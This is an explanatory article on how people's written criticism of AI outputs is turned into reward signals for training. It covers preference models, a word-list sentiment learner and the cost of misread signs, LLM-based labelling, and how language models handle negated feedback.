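# How reliably people's written criticism of AI outputs is read as a reward signal

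## What does it mean to read a critique as a reward?

A critique is a remark in which a person judges or corrects an AI output in ordinary language. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that its summary left out the main point, or a paid annotator might write a paragraph on why one answer beats another. Developers would like to train on critiques, but the usual training methods require numbers. Reading a critique as a reward means using a program to turn it into a number or another form the method can use. The program may mistake praise for blame, or mark down a whole answer for a fault in one line. Researchers have seldom measured how often such errors occur with different phrasings of criticism of AI outputs, and much of the evidence on negation and mixed verdicts comes from other kinds of text.

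### Rewards, policies and preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and then receives a number, the reward, for how good the result was. The rule it uses to pick actions is called the policy. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself, an action is the answer it writes, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn more reward. Essays and emails don't come with a score the way board games do, so Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning the reward from people. User feedback trains a reward model to predict how people would judge an output, and its scores then train the policy, so people don't have to judge every output. Applied to language models, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

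People are bad at giving a numerical reward directly, which is the main reason developers don't just ask for one. Leike and colleagues point out that the rewards people give depend on how the program is behaving at the time. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, yet may confidently pick the more accurate of two answers. So developers collect preference pairs, each made of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one.

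To get from pairs to scores they use a formula from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, which means minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs.

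The formula uses only the gap between scores. Adding a hundred points to both outputs leaves every probability unchanged, so a score means nothing by itself. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a score of −14.5, which one can interpret only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions about people: their preferences are never circular, a single number determines those preferences, and it doesn't matter which annotator judges. These assumptions often fail in practice.

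### Why developers want words

A preference pair records which output won but not why, and two answers to the same question usually differ in length, tone, accuracy and layout all at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the problem with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not. A standard Bradley–Terry model, however, starts by treating every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

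A written critique can identify what a developer needs to repair, which a score alone does not. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of human feedback, gives an example in which one judge rates a one-line summary 0.7 for relevance and another writes "Misses the ethical concerns" about the same summary.

Some experimental evidence suggests that knowing people's reasons helps a model predict their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues had 450 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films. After each choice, participants saw ready-made statements of what the model would infer about their preferences, which they could confirm or change. Adding these edits improved the model's predictions of choices it had not seen. But participants did not write free text or criticise AI outputs, so the experiments did not test how well a model can extract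 reasons from written criticism.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues suggested that users could give feedback much more efficiently if a system learned to turn their utterances into the "rigid format" that a reward model's training data requires. They proposed this as a direction to explore and did not test it. They recognized that the system would have to learn to interpret feedback from feedback it could not yet interpret, so they suggested starting with preference labels and demonstrations and building up from there. Large language models have since removed much of that obstacle because they can parse ordinary English before anyone trains them on feedback. Even so, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe the methods for translating language into a model's representation of preferences as underdeveloped.

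Parsing English was only part of the difficulty. Reward functions score behaviour, and a sentence is not a behaviour of the system. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a theoretical paper about robots, handle this with a "grounding function" ψ, which maps whatever the person said or did to the behaviour it stands for. They then treat the person as choosing an option c from a set of alternatives, with

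P(person chooses c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))),

where β stands for how reliably the person picks the best option. When the options are two outputs, ψ has no work to do, and with β set to 1 the formula turns into Bradley–Terry. When the options are sentences, ψ does nearly all the work. The set of alternatives matters too. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water" perfectly, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. To read the sentence properly, the robot has to consider what else the person might have said.

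### Four routes from a remark to a training signal

Developers have found four ways of doing the translation, or of getting round it.

The simplest way to read a critique as a reward is to have a feedback classifier label it positive, neutral or negative, or give it a score. That label or score becomes the reward for the output the critique was about.

A developer can instead split the remark into judgements on separate features. In *RLBFF*, a language model reads an annotator's comments on a piece of code and produces entries such as "includes inline comments: no". A reward model then learns to answer such yes-or-no questions about new outputs.

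A human critique can also be used to grade the critiques that a reward model writes. Some reward models write a critique before choosing the better of two answers, and with only two options they can choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly prefers one of two answers about the French Revolution, but praises its structure and calls both answers factually sound. The human annotator had objected that the losing answer got its history wrong. Training against the human critique gives the reward model extra reward for making the same points as the human. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this point by point, marking each as matched, missing or incorrect. The human critique then affects the policy only through the reward model's later verdicts.

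Finally, a developer can give the model the text of the critique. The model uses it to revise its answer, and the developer then trains the model on the revision, either alone or together with the critique.

### Five things a reading has to get right

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain compound interest with three worked examples, then replies, "Not bad, but the second example isn't wrong, just too long." Most people would understand this reply easily, though explaining everything they understood from it would take a while.

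Polarity is whether a remark expresses approval or disapproval, and this one expresses both. The user mildly approves of the answer, says the second example isn't wrong, and then complains about one part of the answer. A program that counts negative-looking words will find "not", "bad", "isn't", "wrong" and "too", and will probably classify the remark as strongly negative. A better program still has to work out the scope of negation, meaning the words that "isn't" applies to. Here it applies only to "wrong". If the program extends the scope to the end of the sentence, it will misread the user as saying that the example isn't too long.

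The target is the part or property of the output that the remark is about. "Not bad" targets the whole answer, while the complaint targets only the length of the second example. The other two examples may be exactly what the user wanted.

Strength is harder to read, because the same words can express different degrees of praise or criticism. "Not bad" is faint praise from one speaker and high praise from another, and "just" softens the complaint by an unclear amount. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had this problem with real critiques of AI outputs. When an annotator's comment suggested that an answer had a feature only "partially", they had no clean way to decide whether that meant 10% or 90%, so they discarded those judgements, which made up 13.8% of the total.

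This user never states the change they are asking for. Presumably they want a shorter second example with the same content. Deleting the example would also fix the length, but a user who wanted that could have said "drop the second example". *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which name an action to take, from descriptions, which tell the listener what is good or bad about the options. "Too long" is a description, so the listener has to work out the action.

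The last thing to work out is the critique's reach, the range of future cases to which it is meant to apply. The user may want only this example trimmed, or may want shorter examples from now on. In simulations of a teacher guiding a mushroom picker, Sumers and colleagues found that instructions led to higher rewards when the picker had to choose only once or a few times, while descriptions did better when it went on choosing alone. A listener therefore has to guess how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Mushroom picking differs from chatbot feedback, but Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, found a problem with reach in language models too. Models given a one-sentence request in their prompt, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", also applied it where it was irrelevant. Their method sorts future prompts by whether the feedback applies, only seems to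 apply, or is unrelated. If a user wants only code in reply to specific Python coding questions, a request for a Python queue class is in scope. A question about good C++ libraries only looks similar, and should still get a normal answer.

The table follows the compound-interest remark down each route, assuming the program makes no mistake along the way.

| Route | What the program might record | What survives | What goes missing |
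|---|---|---|---|
| Label the remark | "Positive", or a score of 0.3 | Overall polarity; with a score, a rough strength | Target, change asked for, reach |
| Split into features | "Examples correct: yes; examples concise: no" | Polarity for each feature, and part of the target | Strength, reach, and which example was too long |
| Use as an answer key | "The second example is correct"; "the second example is too long" | Polarity and target, as points for a critic to make | Most of the strength; the change asked for; reach |
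| Train on the text | The remark and a revised answer | The user's wording, if it stays in the training data | Reach, which neither the remark nor one revision settles |

Even a defensible label causes a problem here, because a score of 0.3 applies to the entire answer. The overlong example gets the same mild encouragement as the two good ones, and training has to rely on many other remarks to sort out which part deserved it. The answer key also has a practical problem, since the reward models that use it compare two answers and this user saw only one. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that most written feedback online also covers a single item. Restaurant reviewers, for example, describe the place they ate in and rarely compare it with another.

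Keeping the full text of a critique loses the least information, but the model still has to interpret it when it writes the revision. If the model mistakenly deletes the second example, the developer trains it to delete examples, even though the training data also includes the user's clear criticism.

### How much of the language survives today

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a September 2026 survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, arranges training methods by how much they compress written feedback. At one end, the model trains on the full critique together with the input and the corrected output. Other methods use a judgement only to decide which outputs to train on. Further along, annotators' judgements of each reasoning step become scores, and the wording is lost. Preference pairs are at the far end, which the survey calls "maximal compression". One of its examples is the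 judgement "Response A is better than B because it addresses the edge case", which loses everything from "because" onwards when it becomes a preference pair.

Opinions differ on whether reducing a critique to a single number is worth the lost detail. Tayal and colleagues think the volume of judgements that language models can now generate increasingly justifies it. Li and colleagues complain that earlier methods did this to human critiques and left their diagnostic detail underused. Both can be right, because a developer who loses detail from a machine-made judgement can easily generate a thousand more, whereas critiques from people are scarce and expensive, so discarding most of what each one contains is harder to defend. Tayal and colleagues' survey covers feedback from people, software tools and the models themselves, but its case for compression relies mainly on machine-made judgements.

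Compression is also a different failure from misreading. A label that omits "too long" gives the reward model less information than the critique contained, whereas reading "isn't wrong" as "wrong" trains it on a false label. Tayal and colleagues suggest that rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with what a compressed message loses, may one day be used to measure how much of a critique survives its reduction to a number. They leave this to future work and give no estimate.

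## How is a sentence turned into numbers, and what does one wrong sign cost?

When a large language model turns a critique into a score, it's hard to see where an error crept in. An older system, described in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), is much easier to inspect. It works out what a person wants in a simple computer game from their chat messages, using a word list, a few rules and a regression, so anyone can redo the calculations by hand. The messages do criticise a machine's behaviour, but they are about a robot's moves rather than a piece of writing.

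### The game

Sumers and colleagues first recruited 208 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and put them in 104 pairs. One player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes in its four corners. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, could see the values. The learner had eight seconds to collect shapes, enough to reach one corner. The teacher could then type anything they liked. Each pair played ten rounds, each with a new layout.

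The teachers gave three kinds of feedback, which Sumers and colleagues call evaluative, imperative and descriptive. Evaluative feedback judges what the robot just did ("Not a good move"), imperative feedback gives an instruction ("Top left would have been better"), and an example of descriptive feedback is "I think Yellow is bad". Evaluative feedback appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive in 34% and imperative in only 6%. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to plain praise and blame once the learner was doing well. Some sent irrelevant messages or got annoyed with learners who ignored them, and the researchers kept those messages in the data.

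### From a remark to a weight

The program needs a sentiment ζ and a target f from each remark. The sentiment is a single number that combines polarity and strength, and the target is a list of features. The target of an evaluative remark is whatever the robot collected. For an imperative remark, it is the shapes in the corner the teacher named, and for a descriptive remark, it is the colours or shapes the teacher mentioned.

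Each feature has an unknown weight w, the number of points it is worth to the teacher. The program assumes that

ζ = f · w + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1/2. It then runs a Bayesian linear regression, which means that it starts with a rough guess about every weight and shifts the guesses towards values that would explain the sentiment of each new remark. The starting guess is 0 with a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10. Before each round, the robot draws a set of weights from the current estimates and takes the route that scores best under them.

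Applying a remark to the wrong target can reverse its meaning even when the sentiment is right. "Top left would have been better" has a sentiment of +17 because its wording is positive, though it is a complaint about where the robot went. The program credits the shapes in the top left. If it misclassified the remark as evaluative, it would instead credit the route the teacher disliked. A small classifier makes this decision from single words and pairs of words. The researchers trained it on 685 remarks from pilot games, and it reached an F1 score of 0.86, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

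Sumers and colleagues built three learners. The "literal" learner works as described so far, and the "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid. The third is a small neural network that learns to predict the weights directly from the remark and the robot's route. They recruited 148 new people to teach the learners live. The scores in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

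| Learner | Live score | Number of teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 46 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 55 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 47 |
| Human | 44.3 | 104 |

The pragmatic program nearly matched the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. In an analysis that also included replays of the earlier human games, the pragmatic program beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The same analysis showed no clear difference between the literal program and the network.

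That result is respectable for a word list and a regression, but it measures how well the robot played, and a robot can recover from a misreading if the next remark is clearer. Sumers and colleagues did not count how often the program got a remark's polarity wrong, so finding the phrasings it would misread means going through its rules.

### Where the phrasing breaks it

The sentiment scores come from VADER, a tool that Hutto and Gilbert (2014) designed for social media posts. It uses a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations, each with a score between −4 and 4 that is the average of ten people's ratings. "Good" has a score of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER adds up the scores in a text, with some adjustments, and converts the total s to a number between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). Sumers and colleagues multiply the result by 30. A text whose only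 scored word has a score of −2.5 therefore gets about −16, the sentiment they list for "I think Yellow is bad".

The adjustments are fixed multipliers, visible in the version for NLTK, a Python library for processing language (Hutto, Klein and colleagues, *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*). If one of the three words before a scored word is a listed negation, such as "not", "never" or "don't", the code multiplies the score by −0.74. In "Not a good move", this changes the score for "good" from 1.9 to −1.4, which the scaling converts to −10, the figure Sumers and colleagues report.

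According to Hutto and Gilbert, checking the three words before a sentiment word catches nearly 90% of the cases in which negation flips the polarity. Their sample was strongly positive and strongly negative tweets, so the rate could be different for criticism of a robot, let alone of a chatbot's essay. The rule misses some ordinary remarks. In "I don't think yellow is good", the word "don't" comes four words before "good", so the code ignores it and the remark scores +13. The rule can also apply when it shouldn't. In "Why not skip the bad yellow ones", "not" is exactly three words before "bad", so the code counts "bad" as praise.

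The rule for "but" halves the scores of the words before it and multiplies the scores of those after it by 1.5. Hutto and Gilbert reason that the part after "but" determines the overall verdict. They had 30 people rate altered tweets to measure the effect of exclamation marks, capitals and words like "extremely". They report no such measurement for "but", so they seem to have chosen the multipliers by judgement.

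Sumers and colleagues also split every message at commas, full stops, semicolons and exclamation marks before VADER scores it, which interacts badly with the rule. "Great start but horrible ending" scores about −15 as one remark. Adding a comma after "start" splits it into "Great start", which scores +19, and "but horrible ending", which scores −21. If the classifier takes both as evaluative, they apply to the same route and almost cancel, so the comma turns a harsh verdict into almost no feedback. Either way, the program doesn't learn that the start was fine and the ending wasn't, because an evaluative remark applies to everything the robot collected.

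The assumptions that made the pragmatic program better also cause problems. Teachers often wrote things like "pink circles" to mean that pink circles were good, so the program gives any remark with neutral sentiment a score of +15. But "You took the yellow one again" has no emotional words either, so it would also count as praise. The other assumption is that teachers mention what matters, so after each remark the program makes a second update, with a sentiment of −30, to every feature the remark left out.

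The two assumptions were good guesses about these particular teachers. Sumers and colleagues also had the programs learn from remarks drawn at random from the human games and then play 100 new levels. With descriptive remarks alone, the pragmatic program scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. But most descriptive remarks in the game were about what to collect. A teacher who mainly gave warnings would find that "yellow is bad" also lowered the program's ratings of pink and blue. Under the same assumption, the user's complaint that the second compound-interest example was too long would also lower the ratings of the first and third examples, which the user never mentioned.

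The neural network, which doesn't use VADER, represents each word as a list of 30 numbers and averages these lists over the remark. This discards the order of the words, so "Pink is good, not yellow" and "Yellow is good, not pink" have the same average. The network then combines this average with a count of what the robot collected and outputs nine weights, one for each combination of colour and shape.

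The network learned to handle praise, blame and positive descriptions, but failed on negative descriptions such as "Yellow is bad". These were rare in the training data, and Sumers and colleagues suggest that more data would help. It probably would with "Yellow is bad", although no amount of data can recover word order from an average. The network scored 53.2 on descriptive feedback as a whole, well above the literal program, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the failure.

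### The cost of one wrong sign

Suppose a teacher says three times that yellow is bad, and the program misreads one of the remarks as +16. We can work out what would happen from the settings Sumers and colleagues used, though they did not run this experiment.

To keep things simple, treat "yellow" as a single feature. In this kind of regression, each piece of information counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The starting guess has a variance of 25 and so a precision of 0.04. Each reading has a variance of 1/2 and a precision of 2. After n readings that add up to S, the estimated weight is

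w = 2S / (0.04 + 2n),

and the variance of the estimate is 1 / (0.04 + 2n).

With three correct readings, S is −48 and the weight is −96 / 6.04, or −15.9. With one correct and one flipped reading, S and the weight are both 0. Adding a second correct reading makes S −16 and the weight −32 / 6.04, or −5.3.

| Readings | Estimated weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 5.0 |
| −16 | −15.7 | 0.7 |
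| −16, −16, −16 | −15.9 | 0.4 |
| +16, −16 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +16, −16, −16 | −5.3 | 0.4 |
| +16, then −16 nine times | −12.8 | 0.2 |

The starting guess counts for a fiftieth as much as a single reading, so the estimate is practically the plain average of all the readings so far. After one remark, the estimate has moved 98% of the way to the sentiment VADER produced. Learning this fast is useful in a game of ten rounds, but a single misreading can move the estimate just as far in the wrong direction. A reading with the wrong sign stays in the average permanently and has the same effect on it whenever it occurs. Getting the weight back to −15 would take 32 correct readings.

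The standard deviations are the more worrying column. Before any feedback, the estimate was 0 with a standard deviation of 5. After +16 and −16, the estimate is still 0, but the standard deviation is 0.5, which amounts to near certainty that yellow shapes are worth nothing. Under the program's noise assumption, two readings of the same weight should typically differ by about 1, and these differ by 32. A person would notice that something had gone wrong, but the regression's variance formula depends only on the number of readings, so contradictory readings shrink the variance just as much as consistent ones.

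The effect of this error depends on what the robot has to decide. With a weight of 0 ± 0.5, about half of the weights it draws will be positive, so it will pick up yellow shapes in about half of its rounds. At −5.3 it leaves them alone, which is all this game requires, because the robot can choose which shapes to collect within a corner. In a game where it had to take a yellow shape to reach one worth 10 points, taking both would look worthwhile at −5.3 but not at −15.9.

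Skipping a doubtful remark does far less damage than reading it with the wrong sign. If the program had skipped the remark it misread, the two correct ones would have given −15.8, within 0.1 of the result from three correct readings. The wrong sign shifted the result by 10.6. A program that could detect when the polarity was uncertain would do well to give no score, but VADER produces a number for everything, and the pragmatic version turns even "no idea" into +15.

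More data does not fix a steady error rate either. If one remark in ten had its sign flipped, the weight would settle near −12.8 no matter how many remarks the teacher made.

The calculation makes two simplifications, and neither changes much. First, the program probably spreads "yellow" over yellow circles, squares and triangles. In that case, the average weight across the three shapes is −15.7 after three correct readings and −5.2 after the sequence with a flip. Second, VADER is unlikely to turn "Yellow is bad" into +16. A more realistic accident is that the teacher makes the same criticism twice, writing "Yellow is bad" in one round and "I don't think yellow is good" in the next. Those score −16 and +13, and the weight ends up at about −1.5.

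### Giving the job to a language model

A language model can replace most of this processing. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) argue that one sentiment score can't capture a remark like "the start is good, but the end is bad". They give OpenAI's GPT-4o the remark, the route the robot took and the positions of nearby landmarks. They prompt it to classify the remark first, for example as an evaluation or a correction, and then to list the places the remark refers to and label each as good or bad. They train the reward model on those labels.

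The main test used a grid representing a furnished room. A robot had to follow a particular ten-step path, which the human evaluators could see and the robot could not. The 26 evaluators were mostly university students, and each run consisted of four remarks. An evaluator might write "Go above the clock", and GPT-4o would mark the square above the clock as good.

At first this went badly because people's comments, though written in simple English, referred to things GPT-4o had no information about. Some people wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the robot had to discover both the path and the star. Others compared the route with an earlier attempt ("This is not even as good as the initial one"), which the prompt didn't include.

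So the researchers gave evaluators written instructions to say which steps or places were good or bad, and to avoid comparing routes with earlier ones, mentioning the hidden path or giving directions such as "turn right later". The remarks still averaged about 17 words, but the accuracy of the labels rose by 19.1%, to 70.6%. The share of runs in which the robot followed the path perfectly after four remarks rose from zero to 25.5%, about the same as when it received the true reward for every square it visited.

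The other 29.4% of labels include more than misreadings. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues counted a label as correct if it matched the true path, so any mistakes by the evaluators also count as errors, as do remarks too vague for anyone to place on a grid. People described the routes very differently. When two evaluators commented on the same rooms from the same starting point, the labels drawn from their remarks overlapped by only 10% on average, or 22% with instructions.

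They also compared their method with a sentiment score for the whole route, which they attribute to Sumers and colleagues. The sentiment score never produced a perfect path, and its error was more than twice as large as their method's. The comparison is a bit unfair to Sumers and colleagues, whose program does look for the target of a descriptive remark. Evaluators in this condition had to give an overall verdict such as "it is horrible", which mentioned no places for a program to pick out. The comparison does show how much accuracy is lost when a program reads only whether a remark is positive or negative, and not what it refers to.

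The reward model for the grid swings less than the regression. Each square starts at 0.5, as if it already had half a good label and half a bad one, and its value is the share of good labels. One correct "bad" label lowers it to 0.25, and three lower it to 0.125. But a wrong label still cancels a correct one, returning the square to 0.5, and a second correct label then lowers it only to 0.375.

Two further experiments used a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube. With ten remarks, the arm's reward rose by 40%, and the cube program learned to make an orange X on the front face. When the researchers trained the cube program on a hand-written reward instead, it got stuck with three of the five orange squares in place. However, one of the researchers wrote all the feedback, in a style that suited the system: "The states 6 and 10 are perfect." Even this person kept writing that other states were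 "not completely correct", which the model had to label as simply good or bad.

None of the experiments used deliberately wrong or reversed remarks, so they don't measure how a single misreading affects the robot. The closest evidence comes from a check in which five language models read the same feedback. A label was correct 84% of the time when all five models produced it, but only 43% of the time when just one did. Giving the evaluators instructions cut the share of these one-model labels from 30.1% to 13.5%.

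Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only the labels that most of the models agree on. They did not train a robot this way, but the flipped-sign calculation supports the idea, since a missing label does much less harm than a wrong one. But agreement can't make up for a remark that leaves out information the models need. When they reran the collected feedback through stronger models, the best one reached the perfect path in 31.4% of runs with feedback from people who had been given instructions. With feedback written without instructions, no model got above 8.8%.

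## Do language models read negated criticism correctly?

A language model processes the whole sentence rather than relying on a three-word rule as VADER does, so it should handle negation better. How much better matters because negation is common in conversation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites estimates that 27% of sentences in spoken and written conversation contain a negation, about three times the rate in Wikipedia.

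Nobody seems to have published a test that adds or moves a negation in real critiques of AI outputs and measures the change in the label or reward. In the closest experiments, models either grade AI outputs by answering a negated question or read users' reactions without any controlled change to the negation. The other experiments use trivia, logic puzzles, film reviews and moral dilemmas.

### What "not" does to the verdict

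The crudest way to read a negation is to treat it as disapproval. A feedback classifier could plausibly do this, since the prompt for RESPECT, a method that trains a model on its users' reactions, lists "no" and "not" as signs of disapproval. The table shows how a classifier that always followed this rule would read eight kinds of negation.

| Kind of negation | Example | Correct reading | Reading if negative words mean disapproval |
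|---|---|---|---|
| Negated praise | "This is not helpful" | Disapproval | Right |
| Negated fault | "Nothing wrong here" | Approval | Wrong |
| Understatement | "Not bad" | Approval, of uncertain strength | Wrong |
| Prohibition | "Don't add a summary" | Disapproval of the summary if there was one; otherwise a request with no verdict | Marks down the whole answer in both cases |
| Partial negation | "Not all of these work" | Disapproval of some items, approval of others | Too harsh |
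| Negated opinion | "I don't think this is right" | Disapproval | Right, but wrong for "I don't think it needs changing" |
| Negation inside a word | "Unclear" | Disapproval | Right, but wrong for "flawless" |
| "No" as a reply | "No, that was right" | Approval of whatever "that" refers to | Wrong about "that" |

Flipping the polarity at every "not" would fix some misreadings of negated criticism. VADER does this, and it scores "not bad" almost as high as "good". But *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) classes "Not bad!" as an understatement of "Good!" and notes that two negatives don't always cancel. The flip gets the polarity right but can only estimate the strength.

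Other remarks can't be interpreted without context. "Don't add a summary" is a complaint if the previous answer ended with a summary. If the user is asking for something new, it's an instruction for the next answer, and the previous one may have been perfect. "Not all of these work" could come from someone who tried five code snippets and found one broken, or four.

"No, that was right" is the hardest to interpret because its meaning depends on what the chatbot just said. If the chatbot has just asked whether it should redo a table, the user is approving the table. If it has just apologized for a correct answer and replaced it with a wrong one, the user is approving the earlier answer and rejecting the latest one. The latest answer should then get a low reward and the earlier one a high reward, but a classifier that scores only the latest turn can't reward the earlier answer.

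Nearly all the sign errors in the table turn approval into disapproval. They would probably be more common in some tasks than others, because people who check code, proofread or verify facts often praise work by saying it has no faults, as in "no bugs", "no typos" or "nothing to change". A classifier that took those remarks as complaints would lower the reward for good proofreading more often than for good poetry, making the label noise systematic.

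### Do models notice the "not"?

For years, language models often misread negation. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of models without task-specific training, describes models that completed "A robin is not a" with "bird". When researchers changed a prompt to ask for a possible *incorrect* answer, larger models did worse than smaller ones, and performance was often more than 50% lower than on the original prompt.

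Recent models still make a version of this mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) created 105,048 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks, so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" Using only the questions a model had answered correctly in their original form, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated form, which is always a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer in 71% of cases and Gemma 3 27B, the best of the eight models, in 37%. Larger and newer models did not always do better, as Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

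Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how the open models handle "not". Some parts of the network weaken the recall of "Madrid", while others boost a favoured alternative from the same category, such as "Paris". If the model is highly confident in "Madrid", the weakening isn't enough to prevent the repeat. People seem instead to use the fact that Madrid is the capital to decide what to rule out.

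"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, though, and many people would assume a typing error. Yoon and colleagues checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that anyone would ask them. The task is also harder in one respect than labelling a critique, because the model has to produce a new answer, whereas to label "not helpful" it only has to recognize a common phrase. The experiment is more relevant to methods that have the model revise its answer. A user who writes "the capital isn't Madrid" needs the model to drop an answer it may be confident about, and the results suggest that models are most likely to miss the "not" in this case.

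*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the probabilities models give two opposite answers with and without a negation. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities in a consistent direction, but often too little to change the answer. If feedback classifiers behave the same way, the probability a classifier gives to "negative" would contain information that its final label omits, and a developer could use that probability to set doubtful remarks aside.

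### When the prompt defines "not"

The best results come from a test in which the prompt states exactly what "not" means. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, generated small sets of logical rules whose answer depends on the definition. One of their examples has four rules:

- a is true if b is true
- b is true if c is not true
- c is true if d is not true
- d is true if b is not true

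Suppose b is true. Then c must be false, so d must be true, but d requires b to be false. Assuming that b is false also leads to a contradiction. Whether a is true depends on how we treat this kind of loop. Under one definition, a is undetermined. Under a second, a statement is true if it holds in at least one consistent assignment of true and false, so a is not true because no such assignment exists. Under a third, a statement is true if it holds in every consistent assignment, so a is true because there is no consistent assignment in which it fails. Under a fourth, a statement is false if it can't be proved, but here the search for a proof never ends.

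Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors applying the four definitions to the main set of 120 rule sets. OpenAI's older o4-mini made errors mainly on "undetermined", which it tended to change to "false", and scored 81% under that definition. The strongest of three open models, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, scored between 59% and 74% depending on the definition. Rule order also affected all three open models on more than half of the reshufflings, although it makes no logical difference.

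So the strongest models can apply "not" precisely, and their mistakes with ordinary sentences probably don't come from failing at the logic. But people who write critiques don't define their terms. "I didn't see any errors" might come from someone who checked every line or from someone who skimmed, and logic alone can't settle which. The developer can still define how the classifier should convert the remark into a label, for example by stating in the prompt that denying a fault counts as approval.

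Developers already include this sort of instruction when a model grades answers against a list of criteria. A grading prompt printed in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains how to grade criteria that describe something undesirable and carry negative points. It tells the grader to report only whether the answer meets the criterion, so a good answer should get "false" on these criteria. "Nothing wrong here" involves the same reversal. The prompt explains this at some length, which suggests that its writers didn't trust the grader to work it out.

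### "Incorrect", "not correct" and "flawless"

The form of a negation can affect a model's accuracy even when the literal meaning stays the same. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short logic questions. One gives the premise that Savir must be at the party, followed by the question "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is no. Other versions replaced "incorrect" with "not correct", or "invalid" with "not valid". Across all the models, accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix and 33.6% when it was the word "not".

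Accuracy fell most for some of the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. Guessing yes or no would get about half right, so scores this low mean the models reliably gave the opposite answer. Opus answered yes to 10% of the questions with a prefix and to 66% of those with "not".

Hasan and colleagues recognize that "Is it not correct that...?" can be used to invite agreement. Most English speakers would take it that way and answer "yes" to mean that Savir will probably be there, but the benchmark counts that answer as an error. The drop is therefore better evidence of which reading models prefer than of whether they can process "not", and the models may well have preferred the reading a person would. Critics of a chatbot use this form too. A user who asks "Isn't the second total wrong?" almost certainly thinks it is wrong, and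 a classifier that took the question as an invitation to agree would label it correctly. Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their figures apply to quick answers, which is a realistic condition for a classifier that has to process millions of chat messages cheaply.

Prefixes and suffixes cause a different error, which is more worrying for reading rewards. Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and Flan-T5 on 2,089 words negated by a prefix or suffix, such as "unintended", in *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024). With a couple of examples in the prompt, GPT-4 recognized 89% of them as negated. About 8% of its errors were on words with a positive meaning, such as "fearless". Truong and colleagues suspect that the models confuse negation with negative sentiment because they have seen so much sentiment-analysis data, where the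 two usually occur together.

When asked for the sentiment of individual words, all three models were almost perfect on negative words but struggled with neutral and positive ones. Llama 2 and Flan-T5 labelled too many neutral words as negative, while GPT-4 tended to confuse positive words with neutral ones. The same bias appeared in film review sentences containing these words, where the models were more accurate on negative sentences than on positive ones.

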